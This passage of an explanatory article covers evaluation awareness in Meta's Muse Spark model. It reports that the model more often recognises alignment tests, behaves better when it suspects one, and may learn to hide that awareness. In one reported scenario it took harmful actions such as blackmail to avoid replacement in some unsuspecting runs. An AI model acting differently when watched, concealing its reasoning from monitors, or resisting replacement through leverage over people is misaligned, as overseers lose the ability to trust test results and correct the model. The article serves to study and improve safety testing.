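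The rates behind these averages vary widely. The rate was 36% on DeceptionBench but 7% on IHEval, which tests how a model handles conflicting instructions and has by far the most samples. Pooling all the samples still gives a large gap, with 9.9% for the public tests and 1.2% for the internal ones. None of the nine tests is a set of harmful prompts, so the figures don't show how often a model would recognise AdvBench or TRIDENT as a test.

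Meta suggests two explanations. Muse Spark may have picked up public discussions of the benchmarks during training, or the internal scenarios may have looked more realistic. Testers should keep their prompts secret if the first explanation is right, and write more realistic ones if the second is. They could find out which is right by writing new prompts in the style of DeceptionBench and keeping them private. If the model still suspected a test a third of the time, the style would be the cause.

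Some evidence suggests that secrecy isn't enough. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran internal alignment tests on Muse Spark. *Scheming research* reports the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had observed up to May 2026. According to Meta, the model often identified the scenarios as alignment tests and named organisations such as Apollo. It could have learned about Apollo's methods from the organisation's publications, so this doesn't rule out the first explanation.

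Recognizing a test affects the results only if it changes what the model does. Meta compared samples in which Muse Spark expressed suspicion that it was being tested with samples in which it didn't. The difference was statistically significant in 3 of 20 evaluations, and in all three the model did better when it expressed suspicion. On AbstentionBench, which includes questions that have no proper answer, it correctly declined to answer in 82% of cases when it expressed suspicion and 57% when it didn't. But it expressed suspicion in only 8.5% of the samples, so this could have raised its overall score by about two percentage points.

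The effect can be larger when suspicion is common. In July, Meta gave Muse Spark 1.1 a test in which the model manages a company's email and can take harmful actions, such as blackmail, to avoid being replaced. The model expressed suspicion in 75% of the runs. It took a harmful action in 0.3% of those runs and in 4.1% of the rest. If the unsuspecting runs are the better guide to real use, the reported overall rate of 1.1% is nearly four times too low. Average suspicion across all the tests rose to 27.9%, mostly because this test wasn't among the nine used in April. On DeceptionBench, suspicion fell from 36% to 29%.

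These comparisons can't prove that suspicion caused the better behaviour, because the scenarios that looked most like tests may have differed in other ways. Experiments give stronger evidence. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about work at Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness that it was being tested and decreased when they added it.

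Searching a model's written reasoning for mentions of testing gives only a minimum for how often it responds to signs of a test, since it can do so without mentioning them. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing their awareness, which would make a fall in the rate of such mentions hard to interpret.

More natural prompts might help. Muse Spark expressed suspicion in only 0.2% of the samples in Meta's internal test of flattery. A prompt a real banker typed at work should look less like a test than a formal, machine-written question about misconduct.

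### Hidden test sets and outside scrutiny

Keeping prompts unpublished is the most direct way to stop developers from training on them. MLCommons does this with the official prompts for *AILuminate*, and Meta uses both private and public benchmarks to test refusals in cybersecurity.

A team can also check whether its public prompts still work by splitting a new collection at random, publishing one half and keeping the other hidden. Suppose a model later has an ASR of 2% on 385 public prompts and 10% on 385 hidden ones. The 8-point gap has a margin of error of about 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it, and the model has probably learned the public half. Li and colleagues were able to make a similar comparison using biology questions they withheld from WMDP. The scores were close, which suggested that the public questions still worked.

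Hidden prompts don't stay completely hidden once testers use them. Many leading models run only on their developers' servers, so testers have to send the prompts there. An agreement that the developer won't store the prompts or train on them reduces the risk, but outsiders can't easily verify that the developer complies.

The bigger problem with hiding the prompts is that other researchers can't check the test. Anyone can dispute the label on the question about the wrist test for carpal tunnel syndrome because Choi and colleagues published it. In a hidden set, the same mistake would go unnoticed by outsiders and raise the ASR of every model that gave a helpful answer. Outsiders also couldn't see whether a financial set contained almost nothing but fraud.

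Secrecy also makes it easier for a developer to report only a conclusion. In its April report, Meta says that it tested its assistant against its content policies across many languages and risk categories, and made sure the assistant met its standards before release. Meta sets the thresholds itself and gives no quantitative results for these tests, so readers cannot check the claim.

An independent organisation could hold the prompts instead and let outside bankers, doctors and lawyers check a random sample of the labels in confidence. It could also publish old prompts as it replaces them. Researchers could then look for errors in past results, although companies would already have released the models by then.
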